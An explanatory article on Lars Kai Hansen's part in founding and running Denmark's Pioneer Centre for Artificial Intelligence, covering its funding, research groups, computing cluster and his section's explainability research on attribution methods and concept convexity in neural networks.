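# Lars Kai Hansen and the Danish Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence

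## How the centre was founded and what Hansen did

The Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence is a Danish centre for basic research on AI. It is called P1 because it is the first centre in a national programme of "pioneer centres". The University of Copenhagen hosts it, and four other universities take part: the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), the IT University of Copenhagen, Aarhus University and Aalborg University. The state and private foundations fund it from 2021 to 2034. Its director is Serge Belongie, an American researcher in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images.

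Lars Kai Hansen represented DTU in the planning of P1 and now leads one of its seven research groups with a colleague from Aalborg. According to his DTU staff profile, *Lars Kai Hansen*, he took his degrees in physics at the University of Copenhagen, has worked at DTU since 1990 and heads its Section for Cognitive Systems. DTU credits him with introducing ensemble methods, which combine the answers of several models, in 1990. It also credits him with the first work on reading brain states from PET scans, in 1994, and from fMRI scans, in 1997. He later developed ways to visualise the models used to read the scans. That work belongs to explainability, which covers methods that show a person why an AI model gave a particular output or what the model has learned. The section's web page, DTU Compute's *Section for Cognitive Systems*, describes the section's explainability tools as the first for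 machine learning in brain imaging.

### The pioneer centre scheme

The scheme behind P1 is older than any plan for an AI centre. In November 2018 the Danish parliament, Folketinget, received a bill that followed up on a 2017 government research strategy. The resulting law of 18 December 2018 allowed the Danish National Research Foundation to create a new type of research unit. Parliament had set up the foundation in 1991 as an independent body to fund basic research.

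In the spring of 2019, funders committed 1 billion Danish kroner (DKK) to the Pioneer Centers initiative, according to the Danish National Research Foundation's *Agreement on Pioneer Centers initiative is in place* (2019). Parliament gave 177 million in the Finance Act, the yearly budget law, and the National Research Foundation added 223 million, bringing the public share to 400 million. Four private foundations (Carlsberg, Lundbeck, Novo Nordisk and Villum) promised the other 600 million. The five foundations had preliminarily agreed on two subjects, artificial intelligence and climate/energy, and expected to pay for two or three centres. By April 2025 there were four, according to the Danish National Research Foundation's *DNRF Self-assessment* (2025).

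The Danish Agency for Science and Higher Education's *Implementation Model for Pioneer Centres* (2019) sets out 13 stages for awarding these grants, most of which concern the choice of a director. The foundations first settle the themes. A public research council then draws up a list of suggested directors. Each university nominates up to five people, from that list or elsewhere, rather than applying for a grant directly. A panel of seven international experts cuts the nominations to ten at most. The foundations invite two or three of these candidates to a meeting, then ask those who are interested for a first project description, including a budget worked out with a prospective host university. After a panel review and an interview, a candidate who receives a preliminary offer writes a full description with the universities, and then the contract is signed.

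These rules left little room for a professor already in Denmark to found a centre on his own. The director had to come from "the global research community", and the agency had universities nominate candidates and the foundations choose whom to fund. A university's own researchers could help find a candidate and write the project description. According to the Danish National Research Foundation's annual report, *Årsrapport 2021* (2022), the foundations introduce an interested candidate to one or more universities. Once both sides see a match, the candidate and all the participating universities write and submit the description together.

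### From announcement to opening

On 7 April 2021 the five foundations announced that they would open contract talks with Belongie, then a professor and associate dean at Cornell Tech in New York. The Danish National Research Foundation's *Five research foundations join forces* (2021) reported a grant of "up to" DKK 352 million and said the centre depended on everyone reaching agreement. On 18 October the Danish National Research Foundation's *Agreement ready for Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that the five foundations and the five universities had approved a grant of DKK 352 million over 13 years.

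Research started that autumn. The University of Copenhagen's *The Danish Pioneer Centre for AI marks its official opening* reports that P1 officially opened on 28 March 2022 in the Black Diamond, the Royal Library's building on the Copenhagen waterfront. P1 started in temporary rooms. In February 2023 it moved into the university's old astronomical observatory in the Botanical Garden, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *The Centre*.

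The founding took several steps, and sources date it differently. According to the Danish National Research Foundation's annual report, P1 became the first pioneer centre on 1 July 2021. The IT University of Copenhagen's project register lists the project as running from that day until 30 June 2034. The University of Copenhagen's *Pioneer Centre for AI* dates the opening to the end of 2021, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Danish Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence* dates the establishment to March 2022, the month of the ceremony. The July date falls more than three months before the agreement was approved, probably because the parties fixed the start of the grant period first and finished the paperwork afterwards.

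Sources disagree less about the funding than about the dates. *Leading American researcher and DKK 350 million*, the University of Copenhagen's announcement of April 2021, gives the most exact figure, DKK 352.4 million or about €47 million. The National Research Foundation rounds this to 350 million on one page of an annual report and 352 million on another. The Pioneer Centre for AI itself gives 354 million, which it also converts to €47 million. Rounding does not explain the centre's figure, but it is less than half a per cent higher than the university's.

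Two of the funders have published their shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave DKK 54 million, and Villum Fonden's *Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence* lists a grant of DKK 47,466,667. The remaining sum, roughly DKK 251 million, came from the National Research Foundation, Carlsberg and Lundbeck. Spread evenly over 13 years, the whole grant comes to about DKK 27 million a year. The National Research Foundation's ordinary centres of excellence, its main form of support, get at most DKK 10 million a year for six to ten years.

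### Seven groups and ten challenges

P1 calls its research groups collaboratories. Each works on one theme in AI, is led by two or three researchers from the partner universities, and includes PhD students and postdocs. The leaders below are from the University of Copenhagen's list, except Zheng-Hua Tan, who is added from the Pioneer Centre for AI's website.

| Collaboratory | Leaders |
| --- | --- |
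| Causality and Explainability | Sebastian Weichwald (Copenhagen), Aasa Feragen (DTU), Ira Assent (Aarhus) |
| Extended Reality | Dan Witzner Hansen (IT University), Kasper Hornbæk (Copenhagen), Hans Gellersen (Aarhus) |
| Fine-Grained Analysis | Mads Nielsen (Copenhagen), Thomas Moeslund (Aalborg) |
| Learning Theory and Optimization | Ole Winther (Copenhagen), Christian Igel (Copenhagen) |
| Signals and Decoding | Lars Kai Hansen (DTU), Zheng-Hua Tan (Aalborg) |
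| Speech and Language | Christian Hardmeier (IT University), Isabelle Augenstein (Copenhagen) |
| Networks and Graphs | Sune Lehmann Jørgensen (DTU), Roberta Sinatra (Copenhagen and IT University) |

Hansen is one of sixteen leaders and one of three from DTU. He does not lead the separate group on explainability.

The groups are meant to apply their methods to ten societal challenges: health and biotechnology, climate and nature conservation, education, equality, new businesses and growth, help in crises, the checking of information, energy and infrastructure, security and justice (with ethics), and the work of the public and social sector. The University of Copenhagen had already announced all seven research themes and nearly the same ten challenges, under slightly different names, in April 2021, so the centre's planners had settled its outline before the foundations signed a contract.

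### Who founded it

The centre's formal founders are institutions. The University of Copenhagen's press release for the opening named the Ministry of Higher Education and Science as the initiator, in collaboration with the five foundations and the five universities. The standard contract for pioneer centres, an annex to the Danish Agency for Science and Higher Education's *Omkostningstyper vedr. pionercentre* (2019), provides for only one researcher as a party, the centre leader. That person must spend at least 80 per cent of a full-time post on the centre and is responsible for carrying out the research plan. Other universities can join by a separate agreement. At P1 the centre leader is Belongie, and Villum Fonden lists him as the recipient of its grant.

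The documents contain little to link Lars Kai Hansen to the original idea for the centre. The best-documented claim is that of Dan Witzner Hansen, of the IT University of Copenhagen. *IT-Universitetet bliver en del af nyt pionercenter* (Kickbusch, 2021), an article for the university's website, credited him with helping to create the idea, together with the University of Copenhagen and DTU. (He is also the "Hansen, D. W." whom the university lists among the project's investigators.) Kickbusch named no one at DTU. Lars Kai Hansen is an obvious candidate, given his later role, but that is only a guess.

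Belongie's own memory fits this account. In a 2021 University of Copenhagen interview, *How bird's species made new Professor Serge Belongie world-famous within Computer Vision*, he recalled that "the idea popped up" of a joint effort by five Danish universities with strengths in computer vision. He liked it at once, before he knew it included a role for him. He did not say whose idea it was. By then he had been an honorary professor at DTU for some years, so DTU researchers may well have helped bring him in. But the foundations' announcements omit which university nominated him, and nothing ties Lars Kai Hansen to the nomination.

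So the idea came before Belongie was recruited, but the written proposal came at least partly afterwards, since the Pioneer Centre for AI describes him as "recruited to develop the proposal" as well as to lead the centre. Lars Kai Hansen's name appears at this stage. In March 2022 his department, DTU Compute, identified him as DTU's representative in the working group that formulated the centre's research plans. This is the most specific public statement about what he did. The department did not list the group's other members or the dates of its work, and neither the foundations' announcements nor the centre's account of its history mentions the group.

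*Denmark gunning for global AI leadership* (Wenande, 2021), published in *The Copenhagen Post* on 13 April 2021, called Hansen "DTU's representative in the project" six months before the parties approved the agreement. DTU therefore did not invent the role afterwards. Wenande cited DTU for the centre's aims and may have taken the description from DTU too, so the article is better evidence that Hansen was described this way by April 2021 than that he held the role.

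People at other universities also worked on setting up the centre. The University of Copenhagen named Mads Nielsen, Kasper Hornbæk, Christian Igel, Anders Søgaard, Jonas Peters and David Dreyer Lassen as its researchers in the set-up phase. At the IT University, Kickbusch credited the early work to Witzner and three colleagues, Barbara Plank, Peter Sestoft and Jens Christian Godskesen. Aarhus University's *DKK 350 million will take Danish artificial intelligence research to new heights* only described the areas Aarhus would concentrate on, machine learning and extended reality, and did not claim the idea for Aarhus. Each press office was writing about its own staff, so Copenhagen's list would have left Hansen out whatever he did, and DTU's article is no reason to rank him above the planners at the other universities.

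Hansen's section says on its web page, and in a leaflet that DTU Compute (2026) issued in January with Hansen as the contact, that it "helped establish" the DTU arm of P1. This claim is about a group of researchers and DTU's part of the centre, so it does not show that Hansen himself helped found P1 as a whole. His seat in the working group fits with the section's claim and gives some support for saying that he helped found P1 in a looser sense.

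It is much harder to tell how much of the plan was Hansen's, because the funders and the director also wanted much of what matches his research. Hansen had spent decades on brain signals and on explaining models, and the plan has a group for signals and decoding and another for causality and explainability. But the foundations' description of the AI theme, in the Danish National Research Foundation's *What is a Pioneer Center*, already includes interpretable machine learning for health care and human-centred AI, meaning AI designed around the people who use it or whom it affects. Under the 2019 rules, the foundations chose the themes before the universities nominated anyone. Belongie, the director, told the University of Copenhagen in April 2021 that it must now be possible to explain how AI arrives at its predictions. Since the funders and Belongie shared Hansen's interest in explainability,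 its presence in the plan is not evidence of his influence.

The choice of group leaders is a slightly better clue. DTU, Copenhagen and the IT University together named eleven people in connection with the planning, and five of them are among the sixteen leaders in the table: Nielsen, Hornbæk, Igel, Witzner and Lars Kai Hansen. SODAS (2021), Copenhagen's centre for social data science, reported that September that a sixth, Lassen, would lead work on networks and graphs. People who planned the centre often ended up running a part of it close to their own field. Hansen may therefore have drafted the section on Signals and Decoding, or at least argued for it, but neither DTU nor the centre credits him with that or any other part of the text.

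## Hansen's posts in the running centre

Hansen's work in the running centre is far better documented than his part in planning it. He leads the Signals and Decoding collaboratory with Zheng-Hua Tan, a professor of machine learning and speech processing, and the home page of the Pioneer Centre for AI still listed both as its leaders in mid-November 2026. The University of Copenhagen's table of group leaders lists only Hansen for the collaboratory. Tan's omission is probably an oversight, since Aalborg University describes him as a co-lead of P1 and its project register has listed him on the centre since July 2021.

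A co-lead runs the research in one area, mentors PhD students and postdocs, plans projects and funding, and helps attract researchers to Denmark, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Acclaimed researchers appointed as co-leads at P1*. In March 2023 Isabelle Augenstein succeeded Anders Søgaard in Speech and Language, and Sebastian Weichwald succeeded Jonas Peters in Causality and Explainability. Belongie said at the time that the centre had always intended to keep bringing in younger researchers. Hansen has remained a co-lead. Søgaard and Peters had both worked on setting up P1, which raises the number of planners who led a group, or were due to lead one, from six to eight of the eleven. Hansen's post therefore doesn't show that he did more of the planning than the others.

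### The programme of Signals and Decoding

The group's published programme, the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Signals and Decoding*, starts from the cognitive science problem of how people make sense of the raw data that constantly reaches them from their surroundings. Part of the answer is attention, which selects some signals for decoding and ignores the rest. The group wants AI to help with this selection and to read signals from the brain. The programme briefly describes three areas of work (explainability, self-supervised learning and novelty detection) but gives no methods or dates.

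The group proposes explainability methods for interactive systems that predict in real time how a patient will respond to an intervention. For example, a device might stimulate the brain of a patient with epilepsy whenever a seizure seems to be starting. A model would use the patient's EEG, the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp, to predict whether a pulse will stop the seizure. An explanation could show the doctor that the prediction depends mostly on one electrode over the left temple. If that electrode has come loose, the doctor knows to ignore the prediction. Such an explanation has to arrive within seconds and be simple enough to act on, whereas a researcher studying a brain scan afterwards can take all day.

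Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data. A hospital may have thousands of hours of EEG but few labelled recordings, because a specialist has to read through each one to mark the seizures. A self-supervised model can learn from the unlabelled recordings by, for example, predicting a hidden two-second segment from the signal before and after it. To do this well, it has to learn the regularities of EEG, and a small labelled set may then be enough to train it to recognise seizures.

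The group aims to build tools for "highly non-stationary" domains, where the statistics of the signal drift over time. EEG signals, for example, change when the patient falls asleep or the electrodes dry out. The group proposes using ensembles of models, a technique Hansen worked with early in his career.

The group also wants to measure the epistemic uncertainty that remains after such training. It comes from what the model has not learned, so more training data can reduce it. More data does not help when the recording itself is too noisy to classify. Comparing the outputs of an ensemble of networks is one way to distinguish these cases. If five networks each estimate a 50 per cent chance of a seizure, the recording is ambiguous to all of them. If two estimate 5 per cent and three estimate 80 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the networks have learned different things and at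 least some of them are wrong about this patient. Self-supervised training complicates the measurement because the model learns from two sets of data. It may have learned the structure of the signal by filling in gaps in thousands of recordings from newborns, but not how to diagnose a newborn, because none of those recordings were labelled.

Novelty detection means noticing inputs unlike the training data. A model trained to find pneumonia in X-rays of adults will still answer, perhaps confidently, when given an X-ray of a small child, because its only possible answers are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A novelty detector would flag the image for a doctor instead. The group wants to study this in large-scale use, where even rare false alarms add up. In a hospital system that takes 10,000 images a day, a detector that wrongly flags one normal image in a hundred will produce 100 false alarms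 a day. The group also wants "multi-level" detection. The programme does not define the term, but the levels might run from a single bad reading, through an unusual patient, to a whole hospital with a new type of scanner. Finally, the group wants to link novelty detection to explainability, with methods that show why a model flagged an input. A doctor who learns that a pacemaker set off the alarm can decide whether it matters for the diagnosis.

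### What the group has worked on

Hansen's role in self-supervised learning is the best documented. *Multiple PhD positions available* (Belongie, 2022) advertised nine PhD topics in April 2022, and only self-supervised learning for decoding complex signals had two places. One probably went to Sarthak Yadav, whose project on audio signals began at Aalborg that October and ran for three years. Tan and Hansen were both on the project. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Sarthak Yadav* lists four papers by him. Tan co-wrote all four and Hansen one, so Tan seems to have been the closer collaborator.

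The centre also held a workshop on the subject on 14 and 15 August 2025. It was probably in Aalborg, Tan's home city, since the dinner was in the concert hall there, Musikkens Hus. According to the announcement, the Pioneer Centre for AI's *2025 Workshop on Self-Supervised Learning for Signal Decoding*, the workshop was held because most successful uses of deep learning on signals still depended on labelled data, while unlabelled data was abundant. Self-supervised learning had already succeeded in large language models, but researchers were only beginning to understand in theory why it works.

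The programme had eight invited talks, three by speakers from DTU, two from Aalborg, and one each from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Germany, National Taiwan University and Microsoft. Hansen's was "Self-supervised learning theory – old and new results". Tan followed with applications to speech and audio. Lenka Tětková of DTU was to talk about the shape of the regions into which deep networks divide their inputs, and her colleague Sneha Das about bias, fairness and privacy in speech processing.

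Half of the talks were about speech or audio. The posters were more varied and, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Poster Session on August 14, 14:35-15:45*, included work on speech enhancement, how the human auditory system loses information, the arteries of the kidney and safe reinforcement learning. No title among the talks or the listed posters mentions novelty detection or epistemic uncertainty. Titles are a rough guide to content, but they suggest that these parts of the programme received less attention at the workshop than speech did.

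The group also takes turns with the other six at the centre's monthly Friday talks. It had the slot in May 2024 and September 2025, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's events list, and again on 29 May 2026. *Last Fridays Talks* (2026), the centre's announcement for that day, lists a talk by Gustav Wagner Zakarias, a PhD fellow at Aalborg, on fitting self-supervised training more closely to the task the model will do afterwards. The other talk was about whether large vision models can solve mental rotation problems, which involve judging whether two pictures show the same object from different angles. Neither title is medical, but Hansen's own section at DTU is closer to the biomedical side of the programme. DTU Compute (2026) describes current work there on decoding EEG with methods inspired by large language models.

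The Pioneer Centre for AI's *2022 Annual Report* highlights one line of research for each collaboratory. The entry for Signals and Decoding is about radio-frequency sensing, which uses radio waves to detect things such as movement. The entry names no researcher, but none of the five papers that the centre lists under Hansen's name is about radio sensing, so the work may well have been Tan's or someone else's.

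The Pioneer Centre for AI featured three results in its *2023 Highlights* and credited none of them to Signals and Decoding. One was a model that predicts outcomes such as early death from the sequence of events in a person's life. The centre credited it to "co-lead Sune Lehmann and collaborators", and Hansen was one of its eight authors. This is weak evidence for judging the group either way, because the highlights were a small selection and the list of Hansen's papers is incomplete, since it omits the one he wrote with Yadav and Tan.

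### Other groups working on trustworthy AI

Explainability is a shared theme at P1. Ira Assent, Aasa Feragen and Sebastian Weichwald lead the Causality and Explainability collaboratory. Feragen is a professor in the same DTU department as Hansen, who also leads a P1 group on the subject.

The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Causality and eXplainability* sets out a broader programme on trust than Hansen's group has, and plans to involve researchers in law and philosophy. Much of it concerns cause and effect. For example, someone whom a bank's model has turned down for a loan may ask the counterfactual question of whether a higher income would have changed the decision. One can raise only the income figure and run the model again, but a person with a higher income would probably also have more savings and less debt. Working out those effects requires a model of what causes what. The group wants to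 find the limits of such reasoning with machine learning.

Causal models may also help when conditions change between training and use. For example, if a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine only for patients too ill to leave their beds, a model trained there could learn to treat a portable image as a sign of serious illness. If the hospital then started using portable machines for everyone, the model would make mistakes, even though the diseases had not changed. A causal model would separate the effect of the disease on the image from the effect of the hospital's practices. When he was appointed, Weichwald said that powerful models need guarantees about how they behave in new environments and when users interfere with them, perhaps maliciously.

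Fairness is the other large subject. No training set contains every possible case, so a model has to rely on inductive biases, the assumptions it uses to generalise from its training data to new cases. If a set of skin photographs contains few dark-skinned patients, the diagnoses for those patients depend heavily on such assumptions. The group studies how the assumptions interact with the gaps in the data, and how a model could generalise fairly.

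Both programmes cover uncertainty and unfamiliar data. For unfamiliar data, Hansen and Tan's group wants systems to detect that an input is strange, while the causality group wants to model what has changed. Fairness appears only in the causality group's programme, although Das was due to speak about it at the August workshop. Explainability work also takes place in Speech and Language, where it is one of Augenstein's research interests.

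### DTU's arm of the centre

Hansen is also connected to P1 through his own university, where the section he heads hosts DTU's arm of the centre, according to DTU Compute. The Pioneer Centre for AI says that each partner university received part of the grant to hire PhD students and postdocs and to recruit faculty, and that DTU also employs two members of the central secretariat, the managers for computing and innovation. DTU also houses the centre's main computing cluster, which P1 completed in 2023.

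The cluster is small but modern. The Pioneer Centre for AI's user guide, *P1 DTU HPC*, lists eight servers, each with two Nvidia H100s, which are graphics processors (GPUs) for training and running neural networks. Seven servers run queued jobs and one is for testing. The centre's older guide, *P1-Owned Compute Resources*, listed seven servers, only five of them for queued jobs, so the cluster has grown a little.

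Researchers at PhD level or above can use it free of charge if they have a Danish university email address and register as P1 affiliates. Master's students and research assistants need a co-lead or faculty member to vouch for them. The main limits in the autumn of 2026 were these:

| Resource | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Running time of one job | 72 hours |
| GPUs for one job | 2, in the same server |
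| GPUs for one person at a time | about 8 |
| Project storage | 500 GB by default, from a shared pool of 60 TiB |
| Home directory | 30 GB |

One person can therefore run about four two-GPU experiments at once, but cannot combine eight GPUs for a single large one. This limit is deliberate, as the older guide stated a preference for ten small projects over one large one and ruled out training a large language or vision model from scratch. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *About P1 Compute Resources* directs researchers who need to train such models to national machines such as Gefion, a Danish supercomputer on which P1 has a small test area. Users must also keep their own backups, because DTU Computing Center, which runs the university's shared machines, does not back up the project storage.

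The cluster is also unsuitable for identifiable patient data because its storage does not comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *P1 Compute* directs projects with personal data to a separate system at Denmark's National Genome Centre, which is cut off from outside networks. Much of the medical work in the Signals and Decoding programme would have to run there unless the researchers used public or anonymous recordings.

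DTU Computing Center supervises the cluster, and its head, Henning Christiansen, processes applications for accounts. A board with one member from each university handles policy, and DTU's member is Nicki Skafte Detlefsen. These guides list no role for Hansen in running the cluster, but as a co-lead he is one of sixteen group leaders who can vouch for a student who needs access.

In the autumn of 2024 DTU's *Compute Coordinator in the Danish Pioneer Centre for AI* advertised a full-time, two-year post at DTU Compute and named Hansen and Christiansen as contacts for applicants' questions. The coordinator would help P1's scientists with large-scale computing, manage research data, set up workflows and share knowledge with other computing centres. P1's first coordinator had started at DTU in the spring of 2022, and Anders Bo Sørensen held the job in January 2024. The Pioneer Centre for AI's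 *Computing* now lists Benjamin Starostka Jakobsen in the role. Hansen is a professor and Christiansen a head of IT, so Hansen probably answered for the research side of the job and Christiansen for the technical side.

The following spring Hansen was the only contact for a more senior post. Løkkegaard (2025), in *Faculty position in Denmark*, announced that DTU was looking for a tenure-track assistant or associate professor in AI. P1 would pay for the position at first and add a start package large enough for the new professor to build a group of junior scientists. Candidates could come from any part of machine learning or its applications, not only Hansen's own field. Michelle Cumming Løkkegaard is P1's chief operating officer and works at the University of Copenhagen. She directed enquiries to Hansen, which suggests that the centre's management, and not only DTU, treated him as the person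 to ask about the post, though a contact need not have a say in who gets the job.

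## What the group's explainability research found

The Signals and Decoding programme calls for explanations that a doctor can act on, so they have to point to the right part of the data. Two lines of research from Hansen's section at DTU are relevant to this. Anders Gjølbye led one on attribution, a kind of explanation that scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. Lenka Tětková led the other, which compares how neural networks encode concepts with a theory of how people do. P1 helped fund both. Hansen is the last author of the main paper in each line, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

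### False credit in attributions

An attribution can mislead even when the model is right. Suppose a model has to recover a signal s from two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is noise. The signal and noise are independent, and each has variance 1. In an EEG recording, x₁ might come from an electrode over the spot where a seizure starts, which picks up both the seizure and interference, and x₂ from a distant electrode that picks up only the interference.

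The best linear model subtracts the second measurement from the first, because x₁ − x₂ is exactly s. Its weights are therefore 1 and −1. A doctor who judged importance by the size of the weights would conclude that the seizure involves both places equally, although the second electrode recorded none of it. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, which means it carries no information about the answer but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

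For linear models there has been a remedy since 2014, when the Berlin researcher Stefan Haufe and his colleagues published one for brain imaging. They multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how much each pair varies together. Here x₁ has variance 2 (1 from the signal and 1 from the noise), x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share only d. The corrected scores are:

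- for x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- for x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The correction works because each new score is the covariance between one input and the model's output, s, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂. The original weights are still useful to an engineer deciding whether to unplug the second electrode, since the model would do worse without it. The weight on x₂ is misleading only to someone who wants to know where the seizure is.

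A neural network has no single set of weights to correct in this way. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) therefore corrects one explanation at a time, using a method called PatternLocal that starts from an existing technique such as LIME. To explain a network's output for one image, LIME divides the image into patches, hides random selections of them and records how the output changes. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's weights are LIME's explanation, and like the weights above, they can make suppressors look important.

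PatternLocal then goes back to the training data. It computes the stand-in's output, ỹ, for the training examples, again counting those most like the image in question most heavily. The new score for each patch x is

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable when there are few similar examples. The method uses the stand-in's output rather than the correct label for a good reason. With the correct labels, the scores would describe the task, and a model that had learned the wrong thing would get the same explanation as one that had learned the right thing.

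Gjølbye and colleagues worked through a small non-linear example with three inputs: x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The task is to decide whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. A model can do this by multiplying (x₁ − x₃) by (x₂ + x₃), which gives s₁ × s₂. At any point, the product's slopes with respect to the three inputs are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the slopes are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor x₃ appears as important as x₁. Multiplying the slopes by the covariance matrix changes them to 1, 2 and 0. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME and two related methods all gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

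The exact zero depends on using the covariances of the whole data set. PatternLocal uses those of a neighbourhood around the input, and in a very small, round neighbourhood the input features barely correlate, so the correction would change almost nothing. The user sets the width of the neighbourhood, and a wider one removes more of the false credit but makes the explanation less specific to the case.

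### How well the correction worked

The first test used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images in which shapes like Tetris pieces lie in noise. Each data set had 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Because the researchers placed the shapes, they knew which pixels a correct explanation should highlight. The noise in each pixel was independent in one version, and the researchers smoothed it in the other. Smoothing created suppressors, which are background pixels that could help a network estimate and cancel the noise on top of a shape.

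Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with LIME, five methods that trace the output back through the network, and two edge detectors (Sobel and Laplace). Edge detectors find outlines in the image and ignore the model, but they were able to beat more advanced methods in earlier tests with suppressors.

PatternLocal did clearly best when the class depended on a combination of two shapes in fixed places, and it also did best when the shapes moved and rotated in independent noise. In smoothed noise, moving and rotating shapes were harder for it. It still beat the other explanation methods but only matched the edge detectors or did worse, which the paper attributes to the shapes' sharp outlines. The most convincing result is from an extra experiment that kept signal strength fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. As the suppressors became more important, every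 other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same.

The second test, which was closer to medicine, used 7,500 slices from MRI scans of healthy adults. Researchers had added three to five artificial lesions to each slice, and a network learned to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. In the table, "distance" is how far the importance scores would have to move to lie on the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. "Outside" is the share of importance that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

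| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside, scores above 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Saliency | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
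| Guided Backprop | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Laplace | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

When all scores were counted, PatternLocal came eighth of nine on both measures. Gjølbye and colleagues suspected that the many patches with middling scores caused this, and argued that people look mainly at the highest scores. When they kept only scores above 0.9, PatternLocal came first on distance but sixth on the share of importance outside the lesions, which was still 83 per cent. Part of that error is unavoidable, because the patches do not follow the edges of the lesions. The methods with the lowest shares did well on some images and badly on others.

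The MRI results support the claim that PatternLocal's correction improves on LIME, but not the paper's broader conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks. Among high scores, the correction roughly halved the distance and marked an average of 2.5 patches per slice instead of 4.5. Among all scores, the gain was tiny.

There are two other reasons for caution. First, the researchers tuned the methods on separate images by comparing the explanations with the known answers. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and five of the other seven methods had none. A hospital could not tune PatternLocal this way, because it would not know the correct explanations. Second, Haufe helped create both benchmarks, which were designed to study suppressors. They are suitable for testing a correction for suppressors, but they cannot show how often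 suppressors make explanations of real scans misleading.

In the version they published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, Gjølbye and colleagues added a test on EEG recordings of people imagining movements and reported "physiologically plausible" explanations. This test is the nearest to the programme of Signals and Decoding, but it is also the hardest to judge because nobody knows which parts of a real recording a correct explanation should pick out. An explanation can also look plausible to a brain scientist even when the model relied on something else.

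PatternLocal needs training data similar to the case it explains, which may be impossible to get when the data is private or scarce. A hospital that bought a model without its training data could use the method only if it had suitable data of its own. The inputs also have to line up with one another, as in standard medical scans but not holiday photographs. Gjølbye and colleagues warned that the method can still mark the wrong features as important and called the resulting maps "suggestive rather than definitive".

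### Do networks form concepts as people do?

While PatternLocal explains one output at a time, Tětková's research is about how a network organises what it has learned. It starts from a theory by the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that people arrange things in a mental space by similarity, and that natural concepts form convex regions in it. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points also belongs to it. For example, if a pale red and a dark red both count as red, so do the shades between them. "Red or green" is not convex, because yellow lies between the two. Convexity would make concepts easier to learn, because a few examples would also cover many cases between them.

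Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, looked for convex regions in neural networks. Each layer of a network encodes an input as a list of numbers, called its representation, which defines a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers took all the inputs that a network assigned to one class, such as "dog", and measured the convexity of their representations in two ways.

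For the first measure, they picked pairs of points from the class and placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair. They fed these ten points through the remaining layers and counted how many the network still classified as "dog". A pair with eight out of ten scored 0.8.

Straight lines may be the wrong test if the data lies on a curved surface. The straight line from Copenhagen to Tokyo, for example, runs underground and misses the many cities that a route along the surface would pass through. The second measure therefore used a graph that linked every data point to its ten nearest neighbours. The researchers found the shortest path through the graph between two points of a class and calculated the share of points along it that belonged to the same class. A directly linked pair scored 1, and a pair with no path between them scored 0.

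The researchers applied both measures to networks for five kinds of data: photographs in 1,000 classes, movement recordings from the wrists of 152 people, spoken digits, newsgroup posts on 20 topics, and images of eight types of blood cell. They measured convexity after each network had been trained on unlabelled data, and again after further training on labelled examples (fine-tuning).

Convexity was well above chance for every kind of data, and fine-tuning generally increased it. With random labels, the graph score would be about one divided by the number of classes, or 5 per cent for the 20 newsgroup topics. But any network that places similar inputs close together should score higher than that, whether or not its regions have the convex shape Gärdenfors described.

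Some of the convexity is also built into the model. The last layer gives each class a score that is a linear function of the representation, and the model picks the class with the highest score. If "dog" scores highest at two points, it also scores highest everywhere on the straight line between them, because every class's score at a point on that line is the same weighted average of its scores at the two ends. Tětková and colleagues proved this. The straight-line results are therefore informative only for the earlier layers. The graph score can be well below 100 per cent even in the last layer, and the correlation between the two measures across classes was 0.57.

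The researchers also tested whether a class's convexity before fine-tuning predicts its recall afterwards, which is the share of its examples that the network recognises. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph measure of convexity and 0.24 for the straight-line measure. Correlations of this size account for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation between classes, though Tětková and colleagues called the association strong. The correlations are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not necessarily mean that convexity helps a network learn. A class that looks unlike all the others would probably form a fairly convex region before fine-tuning and be easy to recognise afterwards, even if convexity made no difference.

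The 2023 study used human categories as class labels but collected no human judgements, so it did not compare networks with people directly. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used an odd-one-out task, in which people see three things and choose the one that fits least. Researchers can calculate a network's choice from the distances between its representations, then count how often it matches people's choices.

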